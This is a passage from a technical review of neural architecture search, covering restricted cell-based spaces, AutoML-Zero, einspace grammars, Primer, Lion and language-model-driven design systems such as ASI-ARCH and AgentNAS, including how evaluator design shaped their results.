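
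The case for restricting the search is stronger on small devices, because many larger designs would not fit on them. *ENAS* (2026), which shares its name with the older method, searches for networks that run on microcontrollers. It allows only about 10,000 structural configurations and keeps the primitives that give the most accuracy per byte of memory. Other primitives would be easy to add, but the search would then need more computation.

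In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used cell-based spaces as test beds. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the DARTS cell as the typical design, and *SQUAD* (2026) uses the DARTS space in work on groups of networks that can stop computing early. NAS-Bench-201 is a smaller cell-based space, with a choice of five operations for each of six connections. It contains only 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures, and results are recorded for all of them. *LESS* (2026) uses it to test a fast search method. In *CoLLM-NAS* (2025), a language model ranks NAS-Bench-201 architectures by expected accuracy. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) fixes three of the six connections and uses the remaining 125 designs as a test problem for general optimisation.

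Wan and colleagues also consider cell-based spaces valuable for comparing search methods. To find new designs, they recommend allowing freer connections between cells or starting the search from more basic operations, as the AutoML-Zero system does.

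## Search from basic mathematical operations

Cell-based searches start with layers that people designed. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to do without them. Their system searches for complete learning algorithms using mathematics typically taught by the end of high school. It has no built-in neural network or way to compute gradients, and has to find a formula for making predictions, starting values for the weights and a rule for adjusting them.

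### Programs made of school mathematics

The list has 65 operations, one of which does nothing. The others cover arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each instruction applies one operation to values in a small memory, which has numbered slots for single numbers (s0, s1 and so on), vectors (v0, v1) and matrices (m0, m1). For example, s4 = s0 − s1 subtracts s1 from s0 and saves the result in s4.

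Every program has three parts:

- *Setup* runs once, at the start.
- *Predict* receives the features of an example in v0 and must leave its answer in s1.
- *Learn* runs after Predict and also receives the correct answer, in s0.

For each training example, the evaluator runs Predict and then Learn. It then runs only Predict on held-out examples and measures the error. The memory persists throughout, so Predict can use whatever Learn has stored. A program's score is its median accuracy over several tasks.

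The search keeps a population of programs. Each cycle removes the oldest program, picks ten others at random, copies the best of the ten and usually mutates the copy. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, replaces all the instructions in one of the program's three parts with random ones, or changes a single input, output address or constant.

Many mutations don't affect a program's predictions, for example because they only change a value that no instruction reads. To avoid scoring equivalent programs repeatedly, the system compares each new program's first 20 predictions with those of earlier programs. If they match, it reuses the old score, which makes the search about four times as fast. It still keeps the duplicate, because a later mutation may make the two programs behave differently.

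### The program that rediscovered backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network contributed to the error, working backwards from the output. To see whether evolution could find it, Real and colleagues generated data with two-layer "teacher" networks, so they knew a good solution existed.

For this test they supplied only the 14 operations that appear in such a network and its training. Setup could store a constant or fill a vector or matrix with random numbers. Predict could multiply two vectors into a single number, multiply a matrix by a vector, and take the larger of two vectors entry by entry. Learn had eight operations:

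- subtracting and multiplying single numbers
- marking which entries of a vector are positive
- scaling a vector, adding two vectors and multiplying them entry by entry
- multiplying two vectors into a matrix (the outer product)
- adding matrices

They also fixed the number of instructions in each part and began with random programs of that length. The search still had to find the order of the operations and the memory locations they should use.

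The table shows the evolved program running on one example with made-up numbers. The input v0 is (2, 1), the correct answer s0 is 2 and the learning rate s3 is 0.1. The first-layer weights m1 have rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the second-layer weights v4 are (0.5, 1).

| Part | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | v6 = m1 × v0 | (2, −1) |
| Predict | v7 = the larger of 0 and v6 | (2, 0) |
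| Predict | s1 = v7 · v4 | 1 |
| Learn | v3 = 1 where v6 is positive, otherwise 0 | (1, 0) |
| Learn | s1 = s0 − s1 | 1 |
| Learn | s2 = s1 × s3 | 0.1 |
| Learn | v2 = s2 × v3 | (0.1, 0) |
| Learn | v3 = v2 × v4, entry by entry | (0.05, 0) |
| Learn | m0 = outer product of v3 and v0 | rows (0.1, 0.05) and (0, 0) |
| Learn | m1 = m1 + m0 | rows (1.1, 0.05) and (0, −1) |
| Learn | v4 = v2 + v4 | (0.6, 1) |

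On the same input, the program would now predict 1.35 instead of 1, reducing the error from 1 to 0.65. The update to the first layer matches gradient descent exactly, while the update to the second layer only approximates it. Gradient descent would add (0.2, 0) to v4, because the first unit's output was 2, but the evolved program treats every active unit as if its output were 1.

Whether evolution found a learning rule depended on the tasks used to score programs. When the score came from a single task, the best program contained the teacher's weights as constants. With 100 tasks, each with different teacher weights, memorising one set no longer worked, and evolution produced backpropagation.

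### How rare working programs are

Real and colleagues measured the difficulty of simpler tasks by counting how many randomly generated programs outperformed a hand-designed reference. For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, about one program in 10⁷ beat the reference, even though they had again supplied only the necessary operations and fixed the program lengths. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

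Acceptable programs for a trivial task could be as rare as one in 10¹². A single processor core running at the system's top speed of 10,000 programs per second would need about three years to generate that many. Random search found no solution on the teacher networks. In the DARTS space, by contrast, a random architecture usually performs well.

### From empty programs to image recognition

In the main experiments, Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, and the search started from empty programs and ran on 10,000 processor cores. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small images. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. A final test on full-size images compared the best program with two hand-designed models tuned with the same amount of computation. All figures are accuracies on two-class tasks.

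| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

These scores are modest for image recognition. DARTS networks, trained on more images, reach about 97% on the harder ten-class version of CIFAR-10. But the evolved program contained several techniques that researchers had developed separately. It added random noise to the input, multiplied two noisy copies of the input together through a weight matrix, and rescaled each gradient to a fixed length.

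It also used different weights for training and for prediction. The program kept a running total of its weights from every step. The last step of Predict replaced the current weights with this total, and Learn then restored them. The two parts alternated during training, so the replacement had no effect. After training, the evaluator stopped running Learn, so every prediction after the first used the total. If the weights had been 1, 3 and 2 in successive steps, training would have used each in turn, while these later predictions would have used 6. A total works as well as an average because dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't change which class scores highest.

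No operation on the list lets a program check whether training has finished. The program achieved the same effect by using the order in which the evaluator ran its parts, a possibility that someone checking only the list would have missed.

The evolved programs also used operations for purposes that their names do not suggest. When Real and colleagues started from the rediscovered network and trained only briefly, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 runs with longer training. One program did this by repeatedly taking the arctangent of the learning rate, which gives 0.37, 0.354, 0.341 and so on. With very few training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, compared with none of the 30 runs with more examples.

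The list and the program format still ruled some things out. Real and colleagues note that their space cannot represent convolution or batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from a whole batch of examples. Programs process one example at a time, so batch normalisation would require loops or larger data structures. The programs also lack loops and reusable functions, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately, even when the layers are identical.

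### A grammar for building layers

AutoML-Zero needed thousands of processors for several days to rediscover fairly simple components. *einspace* (Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) uses building blocks smaller than an attention layer but larger than a single multiplication. It combines them using a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing symbols until only operations remain.

| Symbol | Role | Possible replacements |
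|---|---|---|
| M | Module | M M, B M A, P M R, or C |
| B | Splits data into branches | clone, group |
| A | Joins branches | matmul (matrix multiplication), add, concat |
| P | Rearranges data before a module | identity, im2col, permute |
| R | Rearranges data after a module | identity, col2im, permute |
| C | Computes | identity, linear, norm, relu, softmax, pos-enc |

A design begins with one of the first three replacements for M. In a two-way branch, the M in B M A stands for two modules, which can be different.

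Neither convolution nor attention is on this list. A convolution takes one P M R module:

1. P becomes im2col, which cuts the image into small overlapping patches and writes each as a row of numbers.
2. M becomes C and then linear, which multiplies every row by the same weights.
3. R becomes col2im, which arranges the results as an image again.

For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and 3 × 3 patches, im2col produces 1,024 rows of 27 numbers. A linear layer with 64 outputs turns each row into 64 numbers, and col2im arranges the rows into a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels.

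Attention needs one branching module inside another:

1. M becomes B M A, with clone as B and matmul as A. The module copies its input into two branches and multiplies their results.
2. One branch becomes linear, which produces the values.
3. The other branch becomes M M, where the last M becomes softmax and the M before it computes the match scores.
4. To compute the scores, that M becomes B M A, again with clone and matmul. One of its branches is linear, which produces the queries. The other is P M R with identity, linear and permute, which produces the keys and swaps their rows and columns.

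With ten tokens and 64 numbers per token, the queries form a 10 × 64 matrix and the transposed keys form a 64 × 10 matrix. Their product is a 10 × 10 table of scores. Applying softmax to each row and multiplying by the 10 × 64 values gives the usual output of an attention layer. The search space therefore includes attention even if it isn't listed as a primitive, but this construction would be impossible without matmul.

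Because M can become M M, a random derivation might never end. Ericsson and colleagues prevent this by replacing M with C 32% of the time and using the other three rules equally often. Those rules create 2, 4/3 and 1 new Ms on average. Each M therefore produces 0.68 × (2 + 4/3 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.98 new Ms on average. Since this is below 1, every derivation eventually stops.

The grammar covers convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers of any depth, but it has no rule for recurrence, so it excludes LSTMs and Mamba at any size.

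### Starting from scratch or from a known design

Ericsson and colleagues tested the space on the eight datasets that Geada's team had built to be unfamiliar. They compared random networks, random search, evolution from random networks, and evolution from one or more seed architectures. The mixed seeds were two convolutional networks, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The table gives accuracies in per cent. AddNIST requires adding handwritten digits, and CIFARTile is a more complex version of CIFAR-10.

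| Method | AddNIST | Language | CIFARTile | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random network from einspace | 10.1 | 35.3 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Random search in einspace | 67.0 | 87.0 | 30.9 | 59.8 |
| Evolution from scratch | 83.9 | 88.1 | 30.9 | 63.7 |
| ResNet18, unchanged | 93.4 | 92.2 | 47.1 | 72.6 |
| Evolution from ResNet18 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 60.7 | 78.2 |
| Evolution from mixed seeds | 97.7 | 97.9 | 62.8 | 77.6 |
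| Random search in the DARTS space | 97.1 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 80.4 |

Evolution from scratch found designs that performed much worse than ResNet18, although the search space contains close equivalents of ResNet18 and many other strong designs. When evolution started from ResNet18, it improved on it for all eight datasets, using half as many iterations. The starting point therefore made far more difference than switching from random search to evolution.

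Random search in the much narrower DARTS space had the best average in the table, mostly because of CIFARTile. Without that dataset, it averaged 78.9%, compared with 80.7% for evolution from ResNet18. The narrow space suits images like those it was designed for, while the wider space did better on the language task.

A better search method can also make a large space worthwhile. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) used grammars to extend NAS-Bench-201 from 15,625 architectures to about 10⁴⁴⁶. The grammar kept familiar layers but let the search change the wiring at every level, from the inside of a block to the whole network. The search chose which candidates to train using a statistical model that compares architectures at several levels of detail.

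With only 100 evaluations per search, this method found a network with 48.2% error on a small version of ImageNet. The best published result under the same training procedure was 53.2% error, and no cell in the original NAS-Bench-201 matched the new network. Ordinary evolution did worse in the same large space.

Schrodi and colleagues also built activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside a network, from elementary mathematical operations. The best one gave a small network an error of 8.31% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.93% for the standard ReLU and 8.91% for the best function from random search. They caution that a large space may contain a better architecture that a search on a limited budget can't find, and that such an architecture may not suit training procedures developed for other designs.

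A search can do more with a limited budget by using *surrogates*, models that predict how well an architecture will perform before it is trained. The statistical model that Schrodi and colleagues used to choose candidates is an example. *Transferrable Surrogates in Expressive Neural Architecture Search Spaces* (Qin, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2025) trained surrogates on architectures from grammar-based spaces. Using them to discard poor candidates on new datasets made the search faster and improved the final networks. The search could also score candidates by the surrogates' predictions instead of training them. The surrogate that worked best on most datasets was a BERT-type language model that took each architecture's derivation as text input.

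In *Towards Code-Oriented LM Embeddings for Surrogate-Assisted Neural Architecture Search*, Somu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) instead wrote each architecture as ordinary program code, so a language model pretrained on large amounts of code could supply useful features without further training. On NAS-Bench-201, a search using these features needed 34% fewer evaluations to come within 1% of the best architecture.

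### Primer and EvoNorm

Some low-level searches produced components that people could add to existing systems. For *Primer* (2021), So, Mańke and colleagues looked for a transformer that learns more from the same computation. They built candidates from simple functions in the TensorFlow programming library, such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Self-attention was not one of these functions, but the search started with copies of a complete transformer, so every early candidate already contained it. The search could not change the method of adjusting the weights.

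The seed was necessary because 78% of random programs the length of a transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. After about 25,000 candidates, the search had found many changes, two of which accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of the ReLU activation, so an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3, and negative inputs still give 0. The other adds a small convolution after each query, key and value projection to mix a token's numbers with those of the two tokens before it. Another change, multiplying some internal values by −1.12, made no meaningful difference.

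In a model with 500 million weights, Primer matched the performance of a standard transformer while using 4.2 times less training computation. Researchers had already studied squared and higher-power versions of ReLU, and had used similar convolutions in transformers, though not in this position. The search combined the two components and provided evidence that the combination worked.

Both ideas have lasted. NVIDIA used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024. The small mixing layers that improved Allen-Zhu's models in 2025 serve much the same purpose as Primer's convolutions.

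A similar search for image networks produced EvoNorm, which Google researchers published in 2020. Designers usually choose a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's values, separately from the activation function that follows it. The search treated the two steps as one formula and built it from elementary operations, including means and variances. One result, EvoNorm-S0, multiplies each value by a smooth gate and divides it by the spread of values in its group of channels. It does not need statistics from a whole batch, so it also works with small batches. EvoNorm has not displaced the older methods, and einspace, published four years later, offers only batch and layer normalisation.

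### The Lion optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (called momentum) and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched for a better optimiser.

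Chen and colleagues supplied their search with much more than AutoML-Zero did. Each program received the current weights, the gradient, a learning rate and two stored variables, and could use 45 common mathematical functions. The search started from AdamW. They left out loops and conditional statements because these brought no benefit in early trials.

The result, Lion, needs only momentum. Its update takes four steps:

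1. Combine 10% of the new gradient with 90% of the stored momentum.
2. Keep only the sign of the result, +1 or −1.
3. Update the stored momentum with 1% of the new gradient and 99% of the old momentum.
4. Add a term that shrinks the weight slightly, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the total from the weight.

For example, if the gradient is 0.5 and the stored momentum is −0.02, the first combination is 0.05 − 0.018 = 0.032, so the sign is +1. The stored momentum becomes 0.005 − 0.0198 = −0.0148, which is still negative. The two mixing rates let the update respond quickly to a new gradient while the stored momentum changes slowly.

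The program that evolution found computes the sign of the combined value by dividing the value by the square root of its square, which gives +1 or −1. Removing "sign" from the list of functions would therefore not have prevented this discovery. The program also contains clipping and arcsine steps that the published version omits.

A tighter composition rule would have excluded Lion. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier searches built short formulas from fixed ingredients such as the gradient and momentum. Those searches could not have found Lion because they could not change how momentum was tracked.

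Even with these advantages, good programs were rare. The best of more than two million random programs was significantly worse than AdamW. The evolutionary search took about 3,000 days of computing on specialised chips. By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect on the output. Chen and colleagues allowed such statements because a mutation can change only one statement at a time, and larger changes need intermediate steps. The programs could therefore drift, much as RNA sequences do on a neutral network.

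The evaluator tested programs on small tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Some programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues used a series of larger tasks to select the final program.

Lion reduced the computation needed to pre-train some image models by up to a factor of five, and Google adopted it in a system for search advertising. On some large language and image-text datasets, Lion did not differ from AdamW by a statistically significant amount. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, lists Lion's shortness and readability as strengths, but says that optimisers discovered on small tasks need especially careful testing at full scale.

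Newer searches still involve a tradeoff in how much to restrict their programs. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), unrestricted code search often produces invalid or fragile programs, while narrow spaces yield only variants of known methods. The paper's system uses a small programming language that checks data types but includes more elaborate operations, such as restructuring whole gradient matrices.

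### A learning rule without a formula

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its update rule determines how those rewards change its behaviour. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used a second neural network, the meta-network, as the update rule for DiscoRL instead of searching over formulas. The meta-network's weights start at random.

Many agents played different games at once, all using the same meta-network. The system measured how well they learned and adjusted the meta-network by gradient descent to improve their learning. People still supplied the agents, the games and the general form of the learning rule. The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. After training, some of these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

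Oh's *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presented an earlier rule of this kind, which was learned in toy environments but still had some success on Atari games. Oh and colleagues trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then another, Disco103, on a wider set of environments. Both versions worked in games that neither had trained on, including NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat leading hand-designed rules on several benchmarks. The code and the trained weights of Disco103 are public.

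In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to compare methods that evolve such networks with methods in which language models propose code, because earlier work had rarely compared them.

A reader would learn little about DiscoRL's rule from a list of permitted operations, because the meta-network's layers are fixed before the search begins and the discovered rule is stored in their weights.

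## Language models as designers

The evolutionary searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs a little at a time, without using any knowledge of what the operations were for. A language model can write a complete network as code, drawing on what it has learned from research papers and published software. In a general programming language, the primitives are everything in the language and its libraries, and the composition rules allow loops, functions and designs of any size, so almost every design is expressible. The search results then depend on which designs the model tends to propose, what the task description requires and forbids, how the evaluator scores candidates, and how many candidates the budget allows.

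### Beyond the ceiling of a narrow space

The results table of NAS-Bench-201 shows the highest accuracy that any search inside its space can reach, so it can be used to measure how much a narrow space limits accuracy. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares this maximum with the results of systems that have no fixed list of cells. The paper's own system, LLMasTool, followed the benchmark's training procedure and kept its networks no larger than the largest ones in the table. Of the other systems, LLMatic and LeMo-NADe have a language model write code, while the system in *NADER* (2024) has one write a graph of operations. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

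| Source of the network | Designs tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, the starting point for LLMasTool | – | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Best architecture in NAS-Bench-201 | – | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |
| LeMo-NADe with GPT-4 | 30 | 89.41 | 67.90 | 27.70 |
| LLMatic | 2,000 | 94.26 | 71.62 | 45.87 |
| NADER | 500 | 94.62 | 76.00 | 50.52 |
| LLMasTool | 500 | 95.31 | 77.83 | 53.20 |

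LLMasTool beat the NAS-Bench-201 ceiling by more than four points on CIFAR-100 and almost six on ImageNet16-120, so that narrow space excluded better networks of the same size. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the space's five operations from that of its rigid wiring. LLMatic and LeMo-NADe could also choose from far more designs than NAS-Bench-201 contains, but neither reached its ceiling, and LeMo-NADe did worse than the plain ResNet.

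A language model can also use operations outside the list it is given, so a rule against them works only if it is enforced. The prompts in *NADER* include an example where the model uses ROIAlign, an operation for cutting regions out of an image. A checker rejects the design because ROIAlign is undefined, and the model has to write another design.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a task with stricter limits on building blocks. Agents (language models that can run code and act on the results) must build a network that fills in missing words without using one-dimensional convolutions, softmax, division or normalisation layers. The official solution rebuilds the convolution from permitted operations, much as einspace does.

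Lower scores are better on this task. An untrained simple network scores 1.84 and the official solution 1.13, while agents reached scores such as 1.03, 0.73 and 0.69. All four agents settled on the same family of architectures. The experiment tested two ways of documenting research for agents, so it is weak evidence that they would have found the workaround unaided. But it shows that agents could still reach good solutions without the ready-made layer.

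### Arranging blocks and writing mechanisms

Pepe and colleagues at Meta built one system for each of two levels of design. AIRA-Compose arranges existing blocks, which are attention, MLP and Mamba layers. Its 11 agents had 24 hours to test arrangements in networks with millions of weights, and the team then scaled the best ones up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The search produced 14 architectures, some transformers and some hybrids of transformer and Mamba layers.

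At 1 billion weights, these networks consistently beat Meta's Llama 3.2 design and the designs from Composer, an earlier search system. The transformer AIRAformer-D improved accuracy on a set of tasks by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and the hybrid AIRAhybrid-D by 3.8%. Other designs from the search gained more from additional scale. AIRAformer-C scaled 54% faster than Llama 3.2, and AIRAhybrid-C scaled 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a human-designed hybrid. Rearranging familiar blocks was therefore enough to produce a measurable gain.

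AIRA-Design asks agents to write new attention mechanisms and training scripts. Twenty agents worked on Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs. Their architectures came within 2.3% of the best human result on document matching and 2.6% on text classification. On a benchmark based on Karpathy's five-minute training script, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 beat the best published score, reaching 0.968 bits per byte, a measure of text prediction where lower is better.

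AIRA-Compose beat the human-designed models it was compared with, while AIRA-Design fell just short on Long Range Arena. These results don't show that arranging blocks works better than inventing them, because the two systems had different numbers of agents, different tasks and different baselines. Llama 3.2 is a general-purpose design, whereas the best results on Long Range Arena come from methods that suit those tests. A controlled comparison would give the same agents the same task, evaluator and budget, and vary only whether they may write new layers.

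### Searches for better linear attention

Linear attention has become a popular target for such systems because its memory has a fixed size and there are many possible rules for updating it. Every candidate with a fixed-size memory has the provable limits on recall described earlier, whatever else the agents invent.

The largest of these searches is ASI-ARCH, by Xu and colleagues. In each round, a language model reads advice drawn from about 100 papers on the subject and summaries of earlier designs, then writes a new layer and an explanation of it. The system trains the network, and another model analyses the result for later rounds. The search started from DeltaNet. Of 1,773 candidates with 20 million weights, 1,350 passed the comparison with DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of these at 340 million weights and classed 105 as state of the art among the designs in their test.

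They then trained five finalists, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 15 billion tokens. The best, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2. The weakest of the five gained only 0.07 points over DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet, a well-known human-designed improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet in the same comparison, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance. Allen-Zhu had found most differences between architectures hard to distinguish from noise at this model size, even with 100 billion tokens. Although all the models trained on the same number of tokens, the finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory.

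In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) report the same 1,773 rounds, 105 architectures and gain of 0.97 points, so their architecture results are not a separate confirmation. They also used the method to design rules for cleaning training data, which raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and new reinforcement learning algorithms, which beat a standard one by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics test. A list of permitted layers would not have restricted either improvement.

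In October 2026, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* described a search with far fewer attempts. Sixteen agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, worked for 80 rounds, 63 of which produced a network to evaluate. Each round began with a written hypothesis, which two reviewing agents checked before any training. The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a descendant of DeltaNet that separates erasing old information from writing new information.

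The two searches restricted their agents in different ways.

| Search | What agents could change | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | The attention layer | Cost must grow more slowly than the square of the input length; no use of later tokens; computation in chunks that can run in parallel; training at no less than half DeltaNet's speed |
| Team of 16 agents | The form of the memory, how it updates, how the network reads it, and its parameters | Same depth, width, feed-forward layers, optimiser and training computation; each training step at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2's |

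ASI-ARCH also discarded any candidate whose training error fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it had access to the answers. This rule catches a common programming mistake, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

### How far the results moved from DeltaNet

The ASI-ARCH finalists add other paths alongside DeltaNet's memory. PathGateFusionNet, for instance, sends information through short-range, long-range and DeltaNet branches, and a two-stage router sets how much each one contributes. In FusionGatedFIRNet, each path has its own gate, so strengthening one does not automatically weaken the others. Both keep DeltaNet's error-correcting rule as one branch.

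The team of 16 made a smaller change. Its best design, Context-First DeltaNet, keeps GDN2's matrix memory and adds a vector. The matrix's output depends on the query, while the vector adds the same information for every query. The matrix and vector together predict each new token's value, and the vector then learns from the error before the matrix does.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the effect of this order. Suppose the correct value is 10, the vector contributes 4 and the matrix contributes 3, so the error is 3. If the vector first corrects half the error, its contribution rises to 5.5, which leaves the matrix an error of 1.5 to correct. In the opposite order, the matrix would learn from the full error of 3, and the vector would learn only from what remained.

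The agents had tried that opposite order first. It improved text prediction but weakened common-sense reasoning and retrieval, so an agent with a background in predictive representations reversed it. The final design needs only about 0.01% more computation per token than GDN2. It differs from its ancestor in how the parts of the memory learn together, which no list of permitted layers would describe.

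With 1.3 billion weights, Context-First DeltaNet beat GDN2 in every category tested. It averaged 54.5% on common-sense reasoning, compared with 52.7% for GDN2, and 33.4% on retrieval from real documents, compared with 32.5%. The older Gated DeltaNet was the best alternative on those documents at 33.2%, only 0.2 points behind.

### What the evaluator rewarded

The same search shows how an evaluator can mislead even capable agents. The score that guided the search combined text prediction, common-sense reasoning and retrieval of a hidden fact from a long prompt. To save time, the retrieval test gave the network the first piece of each answer. For each later piece, it supplied the correct text so far and checked only whether the network's top prediction was right.

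By this measure, average retrieval rose from 28.9% for GDN2 to 50.0% for Context-First DeltaNet at 150 million weights. In the full evaluation, where the networks had to write out the answers themselves, it rose only from 25.8% to 29.8%. The discrepancy was largest on the simplest task with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Context-First DeltaNet scored 98.4% on the quick test and 1.0% on the full one, compared with 19.2% for GDN2 on the full test. At 1.3 billion weights, both designs scored almost perfectly on this task.

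A separate run used text prediction as its only goal. It found a design that predicted the last words of passages better than Context-First DeltaNet, with a perplexity of 46.4 compared with 52.3, but did worse on reasoning and retrieval. The agents had the same operations and budget in both runs.

In ASI-ARCH, a language model's opinion was part of the score:

fitness = ⅓ × (improvement in training error + improvement on benchmarks + judge's score).

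The first two terms pass through a curve that flattens out, so further gains count for less and less. After about 900 candidates, the judge's score therefore had more influence on which designs survived. The judge scored each design from 1 to 10 based on its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10. An existing human design thus set the top of a scale that partly measured novelty.

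### The same model with different instructions

All 16 agents were copies of one language model, but each started with a different profile of about 2,000 words on a scientific field, such as Bayesian filtering, computer caches or dynamical systems. Each profile covered the field's mathematics, its typical mistakes and its ways of approaching a problem. Only one profile was specifically about linear attention.

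To test whether the profiles mattered, the researchers repeated the search without them. They compared the best designs by combined score, on which GDN2 scores zero and the older Gated DeltaNet scores −1.29. The best design from the search with profiles scored 1.04 and appeared in round 68. Without profiles, the best design scored 0.54 and appeared in round 22, and none of the remaining 58 rounds improved on it. The search without profiles evaluated slightly more networks, so its lower score was not due to fewer attempts.

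Other changes to the organisation also lowered the best score. It was 0.56 when agents lost their private notes between rounds, and 0.76 when they took turns in a fixed order instead of getting more rounds if they had recently made progress. Each comparison is between single runs, so part of the difference may be luck. Still, the results suggest that a search can stop early because its proposals have become too similar, even when many permitted designs remain untried. A few pages of text may be enough to change which of those designs it reaches.

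The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Xu and colleagues ran ASI-ARCH and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving code, with the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts, and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. The lowest training error was 6.4% below DeltaNet's with ASI-ARCH and 0.9% below with OpenEvolve.

### When conventional search takes over

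Jeong and colleagues divided the work between a language model and a conventional search. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases:

1. A language model proposes networks and training settings, reads the results and tries again, for at most 160 evaluations. The best network becomes the seed architecture.
2. The language model marks up to 20 places in the seed where parts could change, and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
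3. An evolutionary search looks for the best combination, again with at most 160 evaluations.

The second phase can create 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations, roughly the number of architectures in the DARTS space, but the language model builds a new space for each task.

Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks and compared it with published results. Seven of the tasks come from the collection that Geada's team had built to be unfamiliar. The language model could inspect the data for these seven, but it guessed the subject of only one, a task about chess. The table shows results for 11 of the 17 tasks. They are error rates in per cent, except for PSICOV, which measures errors in predicted distances within proteins. Lower is better for all of them. The conventional column gives the best result from six methods for the first seven tasks and the result from a version of DARTS for the other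 four.

| Task | Conventional NAS | einspace | Language model alone | Language model, then NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | **2.09** | 2.28 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| MultNIST | **1.90** | 3.63 | 3.54 | 3.53 |
| CIFARTile | **7.72** | 37.24 | 11.20 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract (chess outcomes) | **31.17** | 38.14 | 33.84 | 31.39 |
| Language | 7.57 | 2.08 | 0.85 | **0.49** |
| Gutenberg (authorship) | 50.88 | 45.98 | 44.63 | **44.17** |
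| GeoClassing | 3.97 | 4.69 | 1.60 | **0.97** |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.02 | 21.47 | 16.74 | **15.50** |
| Spherical | 48.23 | 66.37 | 45.08 | **38.71** |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 17.67 | **6.37** | 8.35 | 8.04 |
| PSICOV | **2.94** | 4.38 | 3.37 | 3.27 |

AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of the 17 tasks, conventional methods on five, and einspace on one. As in the einspace experiments, the narrow search spaces did well on several image tasks. The language model's largest leads over them included tasks that involved identifying languages and authors from encoded text. The conventional results on the first seven tasks also benefit from being the best of six methods, picked after the fact.

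Part of AgentNAS's advantage comes from its training settings, which its language model chooses along with the architecture. When Jeong and colleagues retrained its networks with einspace's settings, the error on Spherical rose from 38.7% to 58.8%, which removed most of AgentNAS's lead over einspace's 66.4%. On CIFARTile, the error rose only from 8.5% to 18.0%, compared with einspace's 37.2%, so the architecture accounted for most of the advantage there. With einspace's settings, AgentNAS still did better on four of the six tasks tested.

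The language model's designs improved quickly at first and then stopped improving. On several combinations of task and model, switching to evolutionary search at that point gave a better network than using the same budget for more of the language model's proposals. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the language model's proposals being nearly independent samples, whereas evolutionary search systematically tests how choices in different parts of the network work together.

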